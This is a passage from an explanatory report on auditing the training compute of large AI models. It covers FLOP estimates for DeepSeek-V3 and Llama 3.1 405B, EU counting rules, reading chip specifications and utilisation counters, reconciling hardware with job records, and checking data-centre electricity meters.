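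An auditor would find the mistake by checking the hardware records. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours of H800 chip time for the main training phase, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by this gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, lists peaks of 989 trillion in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format for the closely related H100. If the H800 has the same peaks, DeepSeek achieved about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit one. Either percentage is believable, since DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits but kept some parts in higher precision. The wrong total would require each chip to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak, which is impossible.

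DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training, which together add about 5 per cent to the main phase's total. It also trained an extra module that predicts further tokens and can be removed by users afterwards. Someone who counted only the parameters needed to run the finished model could therefore miss some of the operations used to train it.

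A compute auditor also needs a rough idea of how many chip hours a training run should take. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip hours. The true figure was 2.788 million, a thousandth of that. A human annotator marked the statement as right, while an AI fact-checker caught the error. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 155 years to provide 2,788 million hours.

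### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. With these figures, the architecture method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported total.

For the hardware method, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces Meta's figure of 30.84 million H100 hours. Meta measured utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the setup, and 41 per cent for ordinary-length texts on 16,384 chips. Using that figure and the 16-bit peak:

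30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 19 per cent higher than the other. An auditor should try to explain a gap of this size even when both figures are far above the threshold, because the same gap could matter for another model.

Downtime is probably part of the explanation. Meta says that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the chip hours include the rest, the hardware estimate is up to a tenth too high, and removing the full tenth would lower it to about 4.05 × 10^25. However, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent, so downtime may explain less than this. The chip hours might also include other work, such as later training, so an auditor would ask for a list of the jobs included in the total.

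The architecture method is also slightly too low because it leaves out attention, which compares each token with others in the text and takes more work for longer texts. For a model like Llama, attention increases the number of operations by a fraction roughly equal to the text's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67 per cent for texts of 131,072. Only about 5 per cent of the training used the longer texts, so the whole run needed about 7 per cent more operations than the simple formula gives. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives a similar total, 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

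Errors can also come from copying the wrong figure. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Meta trained the 405B model for 39.3 million chip hours on 16.55 trillion tokens, over more than 54 days. The chip hours were the total for three models, and the token count was a projection Meta had used to choose the model's size. The 54 days were the period for which Meta published statistics on interruptions. An auditor could have used simple arithmetic to question the 54 days, since 16,384 chips provide only 21 million hours in that time. The 405B model's actual 30.84 million hours would have taken those chips at least 78 days.

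### What counts

An auditor has to know which operations count toward a compute total before checking it. The EU's current rules on this are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, still treated as current in July 2026. The European Commission (2025) tells developers in the annex to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples.

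| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in the main phase or later | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
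| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules apply when a developer is working out whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts, so the auditor also has to know which legal test the figure is for. A company that modifies another developer's model may not know the original's training compute. In that case, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

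An auditor trained on other guidance could get a different total. Erben and colleagues recommended excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to trace, but the Commission includes it unless the data is public. They also suggested that a developer who combines several models into a mixture of experts should count only the largest. If ten models each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 2 × 10^24 under that suggestion and 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further than the Commission, proposing to count everything a project spends, which would presumably include its failed experiments.

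The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold but within the permitted error. The auditor has to check whether 8 × 10^24 was the developer's best estimate or the lowest one it could defend.

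The Commission also has a rule of thumb for when the simple formula is accurate enough, but it appears to contain a mistake. Developers may ignore attention if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the length of the text. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that threshold is about 11,000 parameters, which any modern language model far exceeds. Llama therefore passes, although attention adds 67 per cent at that length. The Commission probably meant to compare the text's length with the model's width. An auditor who could only apply the guidelines as written would miss the mistake.

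### Records of a distributed run

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. Llama's engineers split each layer of the model across eight chips and divided the layers into 16 stages, so 128 chips together held one copy. For most of training, they ran 128 copies at once on different parts of the data and combined the results after each step. The auditor can find this arrangement in the run's configuration files.

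How the chips were grouped affects how an auditor should read the training logs. All 128 chips in a group worked on the same text, so adding up the tokens that passed through every chip would overstate the total by a factor of 128. Counting only one group's tokens would understate it by the same factor, because there were 128 groups.

The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks, records how many chips each job used and for how long. Meta's cluster had 24,000 chips, but Llama's training used at most 16,384, and some of it ran on 8,192. Multiplying the size of the cluster by the length of the project would greatly overstate the chip hours. The Commission's method is to calculate each period with a constant number of chips separately and add the results. The auditor should also look beyond jobs labelled as the final run, because a job called "test" may have produced parameters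 that the final model started from.

Large training runs stop often. Llama's had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. The training software regularly saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, and after a failure it resumes from the latest one. If a run saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and crashes at step 10,400, it has to repeat 400 steps. An auditor who added up every line in the log would count those steps twice. The Commission's examples don't mention lost work, but such work presumably doesn't count, since it contributed nothing to the finished model. The chip hours still include it, so it can explain part of a gap between the two methods.

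Checkpoints also help an auditor check the number of tokens, because each one normally records the step at which the software saved it. The total is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each step, but developers can change the size of a step during training. Llama's engineers began with 4 million tokens per step, soon doubled this to 8 million, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Reaching 15.6 trillion would have taken about 1.15 million steps. Multiplying all of those steps by 16 million would give 18.5 trillion tokens, 18 per cent too many.

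If a training run starts from an earlier model's parameters, the compute used to train that model counts too. An auditor who looked only at the latest run's logs would miss that compute, which could exceed the amount the logs record.

Engineers also use the word "checkpointing" for an unrelated way of saving memory, in which the software discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter and token by a third, from six to eight. Neither the Commission nor the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, counts this extra work. The configuration files should show whether a run used the technique. The auditor also has to check how the developer measured utilisation, because some measures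 include the repeated operations.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the configuration file should show how many experts process each token, and so how many parameters are active. The routing records show how many experts actually processed each token. Some systems drop tokens when too many go to the same expert, so the standard formula overestimates the compute used. DeepSeek reports that it dropped no tokens.

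Some developers train one model at several sites. The auditor then needs the scheduler records and bills from every site, and can use records of checkpoints copied between sites to look for any the developer did not mention. An auditor who thoroughly checks only one data centre might mistake its share of the compute for the whole run.

No auditor could read all these records. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. An auditor would then have to test how the developer calculated the averages, for instance by recalculating a few days' averages from the original logs.

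### Training data made by models

The architecture method works well when a model learns from existing text. It can miss a lot when models produce their own training data.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer changes the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best trillion. The updates take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but generating the attempts takes 7.4 × 10^23. An auditor who applied the standard formula only to the trillion tokens used for training would miss more than three quarters of the total.

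Developers can generate the attempts on separate chips, so the evidence may be kept apart from other training records. The auditor would need the logs of the systems that produced the attempts, including attempts the developer threw away. The rules are also less clear here, because the Commission excludes the training of a model that scores answers but does not directly address the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues would count that compute, and doing so also fits the Commission's general rule.

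Distillation, in which a new model learns from a teacher's outputs, also requires an auditor to separate compute that counts from compute that doesn't. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher for DeepSeek-V3. The compute used to train R1 does not count towards DeepSeek-V3's total, but the compute R1 used to produce non-public training examples does. An auditor could therefore greatly overstate the total by including all of R1's training, or slightly understate it by leaving R1 out completely. The auditor needs records showing where each dataset came from, how many tokens the teacher generated, and whether the 5,000 chip hours for later training include generating them.

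If the teacher belongs to another company and runs on that company's chips, the developer can't use the hardware method because it has no record of the chip hours. The developer may have only a bill for the number of tokens, and may not know how many active parameters the teacher has. The auditor would then have to judge whether the developer's estimate was reasonable.

Some extra calculations are too small to deserve this much attention. Erben and colleagues examined a later training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, in which a second copy of the model helped to adjust its answers. The stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. A competent auditor would work this out in a few minutes and spend no more time on it.

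### When the two methods agree

Specialists disagree about which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise and often preferable, and Epoch AI prefers it when enough information is available. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. But the hardware method can't separate operations that count from those that don't when both run on the same chips. An auditor with access to confidential records should use both methods.

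Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 among 23 models with enough public information. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the methods usually agree to within a factor of two even when researchers have to guess some inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. This test might be sensible for a regulator with only a short summary, but it is far too loose for an auditor with the full records, because a developer that reported a quarter of its true compute under one method would pass.

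Erben and colleagues also propose combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. If the methods gave 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, just above it. An auditor should find out why the estimates differ before averaging them, because one may be wrong.

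Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer usually supplies the inputs for both. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It reports 15 trillion tokens and removes half the jobs from the scheduler records it gives the auditor. Both methods then give 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the methods can't detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

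An auditor can make such fraud harder by choosing records that are difficult to change consistently, such as step numbers in checkpoints, and by getting evidence from outside the company. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for two months strongly suggest a large training run. The auditor can estimate how much computation the customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental period and an assumed utilisation. The customer may have used some of that time for other work, so the auditor should treat the result as an upper limit for the run. The auditor can also compare it with energy records.

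Cloud data is less useful when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. A developer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, so that each has data on only part of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could rent capacity in other jurisdictions to avoid checks. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data to support their figures. An auditor could make this request a condition of accepting the job, and should get the data directly from the cloud company so that the developer cannot edit it.

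None of this would reliably reveal an undeclared training run. A site visit would not help much either, because a rack of accelerators looks much the same whatever it is training. Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, or could estimate a model's compute from its performance. Performance could help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it would be poor evidence of total compute, because better training methods and distillation also improve it. Chips that securely log their own activity could provide much stronger evidence, but the technology was not available when they wrote in 2025, and it would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments worldwide. Until something like it exists, a compute auditor's opinion should cover only the training runs that the developer has declared.

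## What must a compute auditor know about accelerators and electricity meters?

To use the hardware method, an auditor needs the chip's correct peak speed and a reliable count of chip hours. Electricity records can help show whether that many chips could have run for that long. An emissions verifier would find the meters fairly familiar but the chips almost entirely new.

### Peak speeds and number formats

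A chip has several peak speeds because it can store numbers in several formats. A format with fewer bits is less precise, but the chip can move and multiply more numbers per second. NVIDIA lists the speeds below for its Rubin GPU, a current chip for training large models. The last column applies the hardware method to an invented 30-day run on 2,000 of these GPUs at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Figure in the specification | Peak speed (10^15 operations per second) | Estimated training compute |
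|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense, one GPU | 4 | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16-bit, dense, "superchip" | 8 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit, dense, one GPU | 17.5 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4-bit, dense, one GPU | 35 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4-bit, sparse, one GPU | 50 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

If the developer trained in 16 bits, the first result is correct and the model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. An auditor who copied the number from the next column of the specification, which is for a superchip containing two GPUs, would double the estimate and put the model above the threshold.

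The auditor also can't calculate a chip's speed at one number of bits from its speed at another. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples the speed. Erben and colleagues say that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, which was a good guide to older chips.

The auditor must also multiply utilisation by the peak speed it was measured against. If a developer reports 40 per cent utilisation, measured against the 16-bit peak, each GPU performs 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations per second. An auditor who multiplies that 40 per cent by the 8-bit peak gets a figure more than four times too high.

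In "sparse" computation, the chip skips multiplications by zero. In one common pattern, the developer sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero. Chipmakers usually count the skipped operations in a chip's sparse peak. A developer that trains in the ordinary way gets no benefit from sparsity, so the auditor should use the dense figure. NVIDIA's sparse figure for Rubin is for running finished models, not training them.

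If a developer did train with this kind of sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. They also recommend using the corresponding peak speed in the hardware method. An auditor who took that to be the sparse peak would count the skipped operations and would then have to subtract them.

Many runs mix number formats. A developer may do most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits, keep a few sensitive calculations in 16 or 32, and change the mixture partway through. Matrix multiplications account for nearly all the arithmetic, so the auditor should find out which format was used for them in each phase, then do a separate calculation for each phase.

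Specifications can change after a chip's launch, so the auditor should keep a dated copy of the specification used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's memory speed as 22 terabytes per second in January 2026, but NVIDIA's current page gives 19.2. The 4-bit training speed is the same in both, though an auditor can't assume the same of every chip.

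### What utilisation counters measure

The usual counter in monitoring software shows how often a chip is busy, not how much arithmetic it does. Suppose a Rubin chip, whose memory moves 19.2 terabytes per second, adds two very long lists of 16-bit numbers. Each addition moves six bytes, because the chip reads two numbers and writes one. The chip can therefore do 3.2 × 10^12 additions per second, which is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The counter would still show 100 per cent, because the chip is never idle.

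Multiplying large matrices is much more efficient because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. To reach its 16-bit peak, Rubin must perform about 208 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns allows more than 2,700 operations per byte. Training a language model involves both kinds of work, as well as waiting for results from other chips. A waiting chip often runs a small communication program, so the counter may record the wait as busy time.

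More detailed counters record how often the chip's matrix units are active, which is closer to what an auditor wants. But a matrix unit can be active without working at full speed, and it may be repeating calculations that the Commission doesn't count. An auditor can estimate utilisation better by multiplying the number of tokens the run processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. The auditor can then check that figure against the counters. If a developer reports 45 per cent utilisation but the counters show the matrix units were active only 20 per cent of the time, at least one of those figures is wrong.

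Counters are even less informative when programs share a chip. Erben and colleagues note that the utilisation figure doesn't distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit inference (running a finished model) on the same GPU. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format and accepting that the estimate may be too high. This might double the estimate on an older chip, and could make it almost nine times too high on a Rubin GPU that combined 16-bit training with 4-bit inference. Such sharing is probably rare in large training runs, so an auditor who finds it should ask for each program's records instead of relying on this rule.

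### Matching chips to jobs

To count chip hours, an auditor has to match the developer's list of the hardware it owns or rents to the machines in the data centre and the jobs in the scheduler. The hardware list normally gives serial numbers, but the scheduler often uses names that engineers gave to the servers, so the auditor also needs a record that links each name to a rack and its chips.

The auditor should pick serial numbers from the hardware list and find those chips in the building, to check that the listed hardware exists. The auditor should also pick chips in the building and look for them on the list, to check that the list is complete. The second check matters more if the developer has a reason to under-report. Software can read the serial numbers of many GPUs without anyone opening the servers, but the auditor should watch someone run it and compare a few results with the labels.

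When a technician replaces a failed GPU, the server keeps its name, but the new chip has a different serial number. An auditor who didn't know about the repair might conclude that the developer had reported a nonexistent chip or hidden a real one. The repair log should show the date of the replacement and where the old chip went.

Product names can also mislead. Lockwood notes that NVIDIA has used both NVL144 and NVL72 for its Rubin racks. The larger number counts the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. 100 NVL144 racks listed in an inventory contain 7,200 GPUs, though an auditor might infer 14,400 from the name.

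With the correct number of GPUs, the auditor can balance the available chip hours against the hours recorded, much as an emissions auditor balances fuel deliveries against consumption and stock. In 90 days, 7,200 GPUs provide about 15.6 million chip hours. Suppose the scheduler logged 11.4 million hours for the declared training run and 2.3 million for other jobs, and the maintenance records list 1.1 million hours of idleness and repair. About 750,000 hours are unaccounted for. The explanation may be harmless, such as engineers using some servers without the scheduler, but the auditor has to find out what those servers were doing.

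Outside records can help an auditor check completeness. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could require chip vendors to disclose large sales. Without such a rule, an auditor could ask the developer to authorise its suppliers to confirm what they delivered, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance.

### Hardware attestation

In a process called attestation, some chips use a secret key from the manufacturer to sign a record of their identity and the low-level software they are running. An auditor can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced the record and that its software was an approved version.

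This is useful for an inventory but helps little in measuring training compute. A signature made today does not show how many operations the chip performed last spring, which model it was training, or whether the developer left other chips off the list. Secure activity logs could fill some of these gaps, but they did not exist in 2025, according to Erben and colleagues.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya designs a system that rival countries could use to check each other's AI work. People would still have to guard the building and inspect the wiring, because the design does not rely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals as the only protection. Signing keys require trust in everyone who made the chip, and Cankaya doubts that seals will provide full assurance against a highly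 capable opponent in the near future, if ever.

Cankaya proposes putting small devices on the network cables to record digital fingerprints of the data passing through. The data centre's owner would keep the data, and inspectors could later choose random samples, check them against the fingerprints and rerun the calculations in a secure room. The devices could in principle use existing components, but the paper is a draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, so no auditor can use the system yet.

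Cankaya assumes the opponent is a government working with all its technology companies. A commercial auditor would normally face a much weaker opponent, so it could reasonably rely more on a chip's signature. But Cankaya also warns, and this applies to any audit, that a failed check may come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software, and the result doesn't show which. An auditor would need to know how often checks fail when no one is cheating before accusing anyone.

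### From the utility meter to the rack

Electricity enters a data centre through one or more utility meters. It passes through transformers and switches, and usually through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the computers running if the grid fails. Distribution units then carry it to the racks. Some of the electricity goes to cooling, lighting and other equipment instead, and some turns into heat in the cables and the UPS.

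Facility load is the power the whole site uses, while IT load is the power used by its servers, storage and networks. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. If a site uses 40 GWh (gigawatt-hours, or millions of kilowatt-hours) and its IT equipment uses 32 GWh of that, the PUE is 1.25.

The EU already has rules for measuring both. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. Four racks of Rubin GPUs would probably reach that threshold, so the rules should cover any EU site that trains a very large model, unless an exemption applies.

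Operators must measure total energy where it enters the data centre. The total must include every secondary supply and back-up generator, and fuel used for cooling. Operators measure IT energy at every UPS that serves IT equipment. If a site has no UPS, they can measure it at the distribution units or at another point they specify. The method comes from the European standard EN 50600-4-2 or an equivalent.

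An auditor needs to know where each meter is, because two data centres with identical equipment can report different IT energy if they meter it at different points. A meter at the UPS includes losses in the cables between the UPS and the racks, whereas a meter on the rack leaves them out.

These rules are changing. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of a July 2026 draft, operators will have to measure IT energy at the racks. The firm expects this to improve PUE values, but it would probably worsen them, because moving the meter closer to the computers reduces the measured IT energy and so raises the ratio. The values may improve in the sense of becoming more accurate.

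The European Commission published the new rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It is unclear whether the rules had entered into force by early December. Linklaters expected the first labels, which grade each site's energy and water efficiency from A to G, by August 2027.

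A data centre's label would be little help to a compute auditor because it will give a grade for PUE, not the site's monthly energy use. Under the 2024 rules, the European Commission and the member states must keep each site's figures confidential and publish only totals and averages. Even the confidential report covers a calendar year, whereas a large training run typically lasts two to four months. The auditor would have to get hourly or 15-minute readings from the data centre.

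Operators also don't yet have to have their reports checked by a third party, so an auditor can't assume that anyone has checked a reported figure. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) ask operators to state whether a third party has validated their monitoring and reporting under a certification scheme. Linklaters says the Commission must review the rules by the end of 2028 and will consider partial certification or auditing when it does.

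The reported total may also legitimately differ from the sum of the meter readings. Under the March draft, operators are to subtract electricity they use to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse, for example with a heat pump. An auditor who treated the reported total as the site's full consumption would underestimate the electricity used there.

On-site generation can cause a much larger error. A data centre with its own gas turbines may take little electricity from the grid, so an auditor who looked only at utility bills would miss most of its consumption. Emissions auditors have an advantage here because they are used to comparing a turbine's fuel with its output. In the EU, a large turbine may also fall under the Emissions Trading System, in which case a verifier has already checked its fuel use.

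### Faulty meters, missing data and shared halls

The 2024 regulation requires operators to keep records of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years. It does not itself set an accuracy class or a calibration interval for the meters. A compute auditor would therefore have to examine the specifications and calibration certificates and decide whether they are good enough.

A meter accurate to within 1 per cent is more than adequate for an energy check, but bad installation is a greater danger. Meters for large currents usually measure a small, proportional current from a device called a current transformer, then multiply the result by a fixed ratio. If someone sets the ratio to 1,000:5 when the transformer is 2,000:5, the meter shows half the true energy. The meter could still have a valid calibration certificate, because the meter itself works correctly. An auditor can catch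 the mistake by comparing the setting with the transformer's label, or by comparing the meter's reading with the total from the meters downstream.

Readings also go missing when a data logger fails. Suppose a run lasts 78 days, but the logger records only 73 of them, totaling 26.0 GWh of IT energy. Filling the gap with the daily average gives 27.8 GWh. But if the scheduler shows that the chips were idle for two of the missing days, the total should be about 27.1 GWh, plus whatever the idle chips used. Many meters also keep a running total, like the odometer in a car. If the meter kept working while the logger was broken, the auditor can subtract the total before the gap from the total after it instead of estimating.

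In the first reporting period, the European Commission let operators omit figures for total and IT energy if they couldn't measure them for technical reasons and explained why. An auditor who finds these figures missing for an old run may therefore be looking at a gap that the rules allowed.

Many developers rent space in colocation data centres, where the operator supplies the building and power but customers install their own servers. The operator may know how much electricity each customer used, but only the customer knows what the servers were doing. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research and advisory organisation, describes this division between companies as a challenge even for ordinary reporting. The Commission lets colocation operators collect data from their customers through an anonymous system. This protects customers' secrets, but anonymous figures can't support a statement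 about one developer, so a compute auditor would need permission from both the operator and the developer to connect their records.

Where customers share a hall without separate meters, someone has to estimate how much energy each customer used. Multiplying the number of chips of each type by their hours of use and typical power would give a better estimate than dividing the energy by floor area. Floor area is a poor guide because a rack of GPUs can use many times as much electricity as a rack of storage disks.

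A single company can have the same problem if it trains a model, tests others and serves customers in the same hall. The auditor can compare the electricity readings with the job records hour by hour. When a large training job crashes, thousands of chips stop work together and the hall's power should drop within minutes. If the scheduler shows a crash at 2 a.m. but power stays level until morning, the chips may have switched to another job or the log may be wrong. A week of high power with no recorded jobs would be more serious.

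Cooling energy is harder to divide because the equipment is shared. The usual approach is to multiply each job's IT energy by the site's PUE. This works well if the halls are similar, but badly if an old, inefficient hall and a new liquid-cooled one share a meter, or if the auditor applies a yearly average to a run in a hot summer.

### An energy check

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, each rated at a maximum of 700 watts. No metered electricity figure for the run appears to be public, but an auditor could estimate what the meters should have shown.

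The table starts with an assumed average power for each GPU, which is often below the rated maximum because chips spend time waiting. It multiplies this by an assumed factor to include the processors, memory, fans and network equipment, then by PUE to include cooling and other losses. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), estimates that Europe's data centres have an average PUE of 1.6 and could reach 1.2 with the best current technology. The low case uses 1.1 because the most efficient sites do better than 1.2.

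| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average power per GPU | 0.5 kW | 0.6 kW | 0.7 kW | 1.4 |
| Energy of the GPUs | 15.4 GWh | 18.5 GWh | 21.6 GWh | 1.4 |
| Factor for other IT equipment | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Total IT energy | 20.0 GWh | 27.8 GWh | 38.9 GWh | 1.9 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Energy of the whole site | 22.1 GWh | 33.3 GWh | 62.2 GWh | 2.8 |

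None of the three factors varies by much more than half, but together they make the highest estimate nearly three times the lowest. They are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle.

With assumptions this loose, the check can detect only a very large understatement of chip hours. Suppose the meters show 33 GWh for the run, which is consistent with the true figure of 30.84 million chip hours. If the developer had reported only half as many hours, the expected range would be 11 to 31 GWh, and the reading would be just above it. But if it had reported 80 per cent of the true hours, the range would be about 18 to 50 GWh, and the auditor would not notice the understatement.

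Better measurements would make it much more sensitive. Suppose the racks have their own meters, and the auditor watches a similar job and finds that the equipment uses 0.9 kW per GPU, give or take 5 per cent. The full number of chip hours would then require between 26.4 and 29.1 GWh of IT energy, while 80 per cent of them would require between 21.1 and 23.3 GWh. A reading of 27.8 GWh would expose the understatement, and the auditor wouldn't need to know the PUE.

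The auditor must also use a power figure for the right equipment. NVIDIA's design for a 100 MW data centre contains 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kW of site power per GPU. That is more than twice the middle estimate of about 1.1 kW for Meta's H100s. Using the Rubin figure for the Llama run would put its electricity use at 77 GWh.

### Why energy does not give an exact FLOP count

An auditor can't work out how many operations a training run performed from its electricity use alone, because the energy per operation varies widely with number format and utilisation. If each Rubin GPU accounts for 2.5 kW of site power and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.3 GWh in 16 bits but 0.5 GWh in 4 bits. At 20 per cent utilisation and the same power, the 16-bit run would take 8.7 GWh, because the chips would need twice as long.

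Unusual training methods widen the range further. Erben and colleagues cite research in which replacing most of a model's multiplications with additions reduced the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of about 9 to 39 compared with conventional models.

An auditor can still use energy to set a rough upper limit on training compute. One GWh would power 400,000 hours of Rubin time at 2.5 kW. If the developer trained entirely in 16 bits, the chips could have performed at most about 5.8 × 10^24 operations in that time, even at peak speed. A claim to have trained a 10^25 FLOP model with this electricity would be implausible. In 4 bits, however, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, so the auditor could not tell from the same reading whether the model was above the EU's threshold.

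Erben and colleagues propose using energy only to infer how many hours the hardware ran, then comparing that number with the other estimates. This is more reasonable because a chip's power varies less than the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. It works only if the energy figure comes from meters, not from the developer's own estimate.

### Existing skills and new ones

An emissions auditor knows how to trace a total to its source, check a calibration certificate, choose a sample and deal with missing readings, but has mostly worked with fuel and chimney instruments, because a European factory's annual emissions report doesn't cover the electricity it buys. An energy auditor, who examines how buildings and factories use energy, is more likely to know about current transformers, UPS losses and PUE. Neither would normally know which of Rubin's peak speeds applies to a training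 run, or why a GPU that is always busy may be doing little arithmetic.

The table lists what each task requires and how someone could demonstrate the skill. The exercises are suggestions, not requirements of any existing scheme.

| Task | Knowledge needed | Evidence of skill | Typical error | Who is likely to have it already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the peak speed | Number formats, dense and sparse figures, how chips are packaged | Selects the right figures for a run that changed format halfway through | Uses a superchip's speed for one GPU | Neither |
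| Interpret utilisation | What each counter records, limits of memory speed | Explains why a chip that was busy 98 per cent of the time reached 35 per cent of its peak | Multiplies peak speed by the share of time the chip was busy | Neither |
| Reconcile chips and jobs | Serial numbers, repair logs, scheduler records | Finds chips that someone has deliberately left off a test inventory | Counts GPUs from the name of the rack | Both know stock checks, but not job records |
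| Assess attestation | Digital signatures, signing keys, ways to tamper with hardware | States what a signed record leaves unproved | Treats proof that a chip is genuine as proof of what it did | Neither |
| Check electricity meters | Current transformers, calibration, measurement points | Finds a wrong transformer ratio on site | Accepts a certificate for the meter without checking the installation | Energy auditors; emissions auditors know the principles |
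| Fill gaps in readings | Running totals, substitute data, outages | Reconstructs a missing week and explains the uncertainty | Uses an average for days when the chips were idle | Both |
| Separate training from other work | PUE, shared cooling, power patterns of training jobs | Matches a hall's hourly power to its job records | Divides energy by floor area | Energy auditors know how to divide energy, but not how to read job records |
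| Estimate a run's energy | Power of chips and servers, how errors combine | Gives a range and says how large an understatement it could miss | Converts energy directly into an exact FLOP count | Both can do the arithmetic, but would need to learn about the equipment |

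## What qualifications are asked of AI auditors today?

No scheme for AI auditors appears to test whether they can check a training compute figure. The main schemes concern how companies manage AI or whether their models are safe, and few specify how an auditor should prove competence.

### Certifying AI management systems

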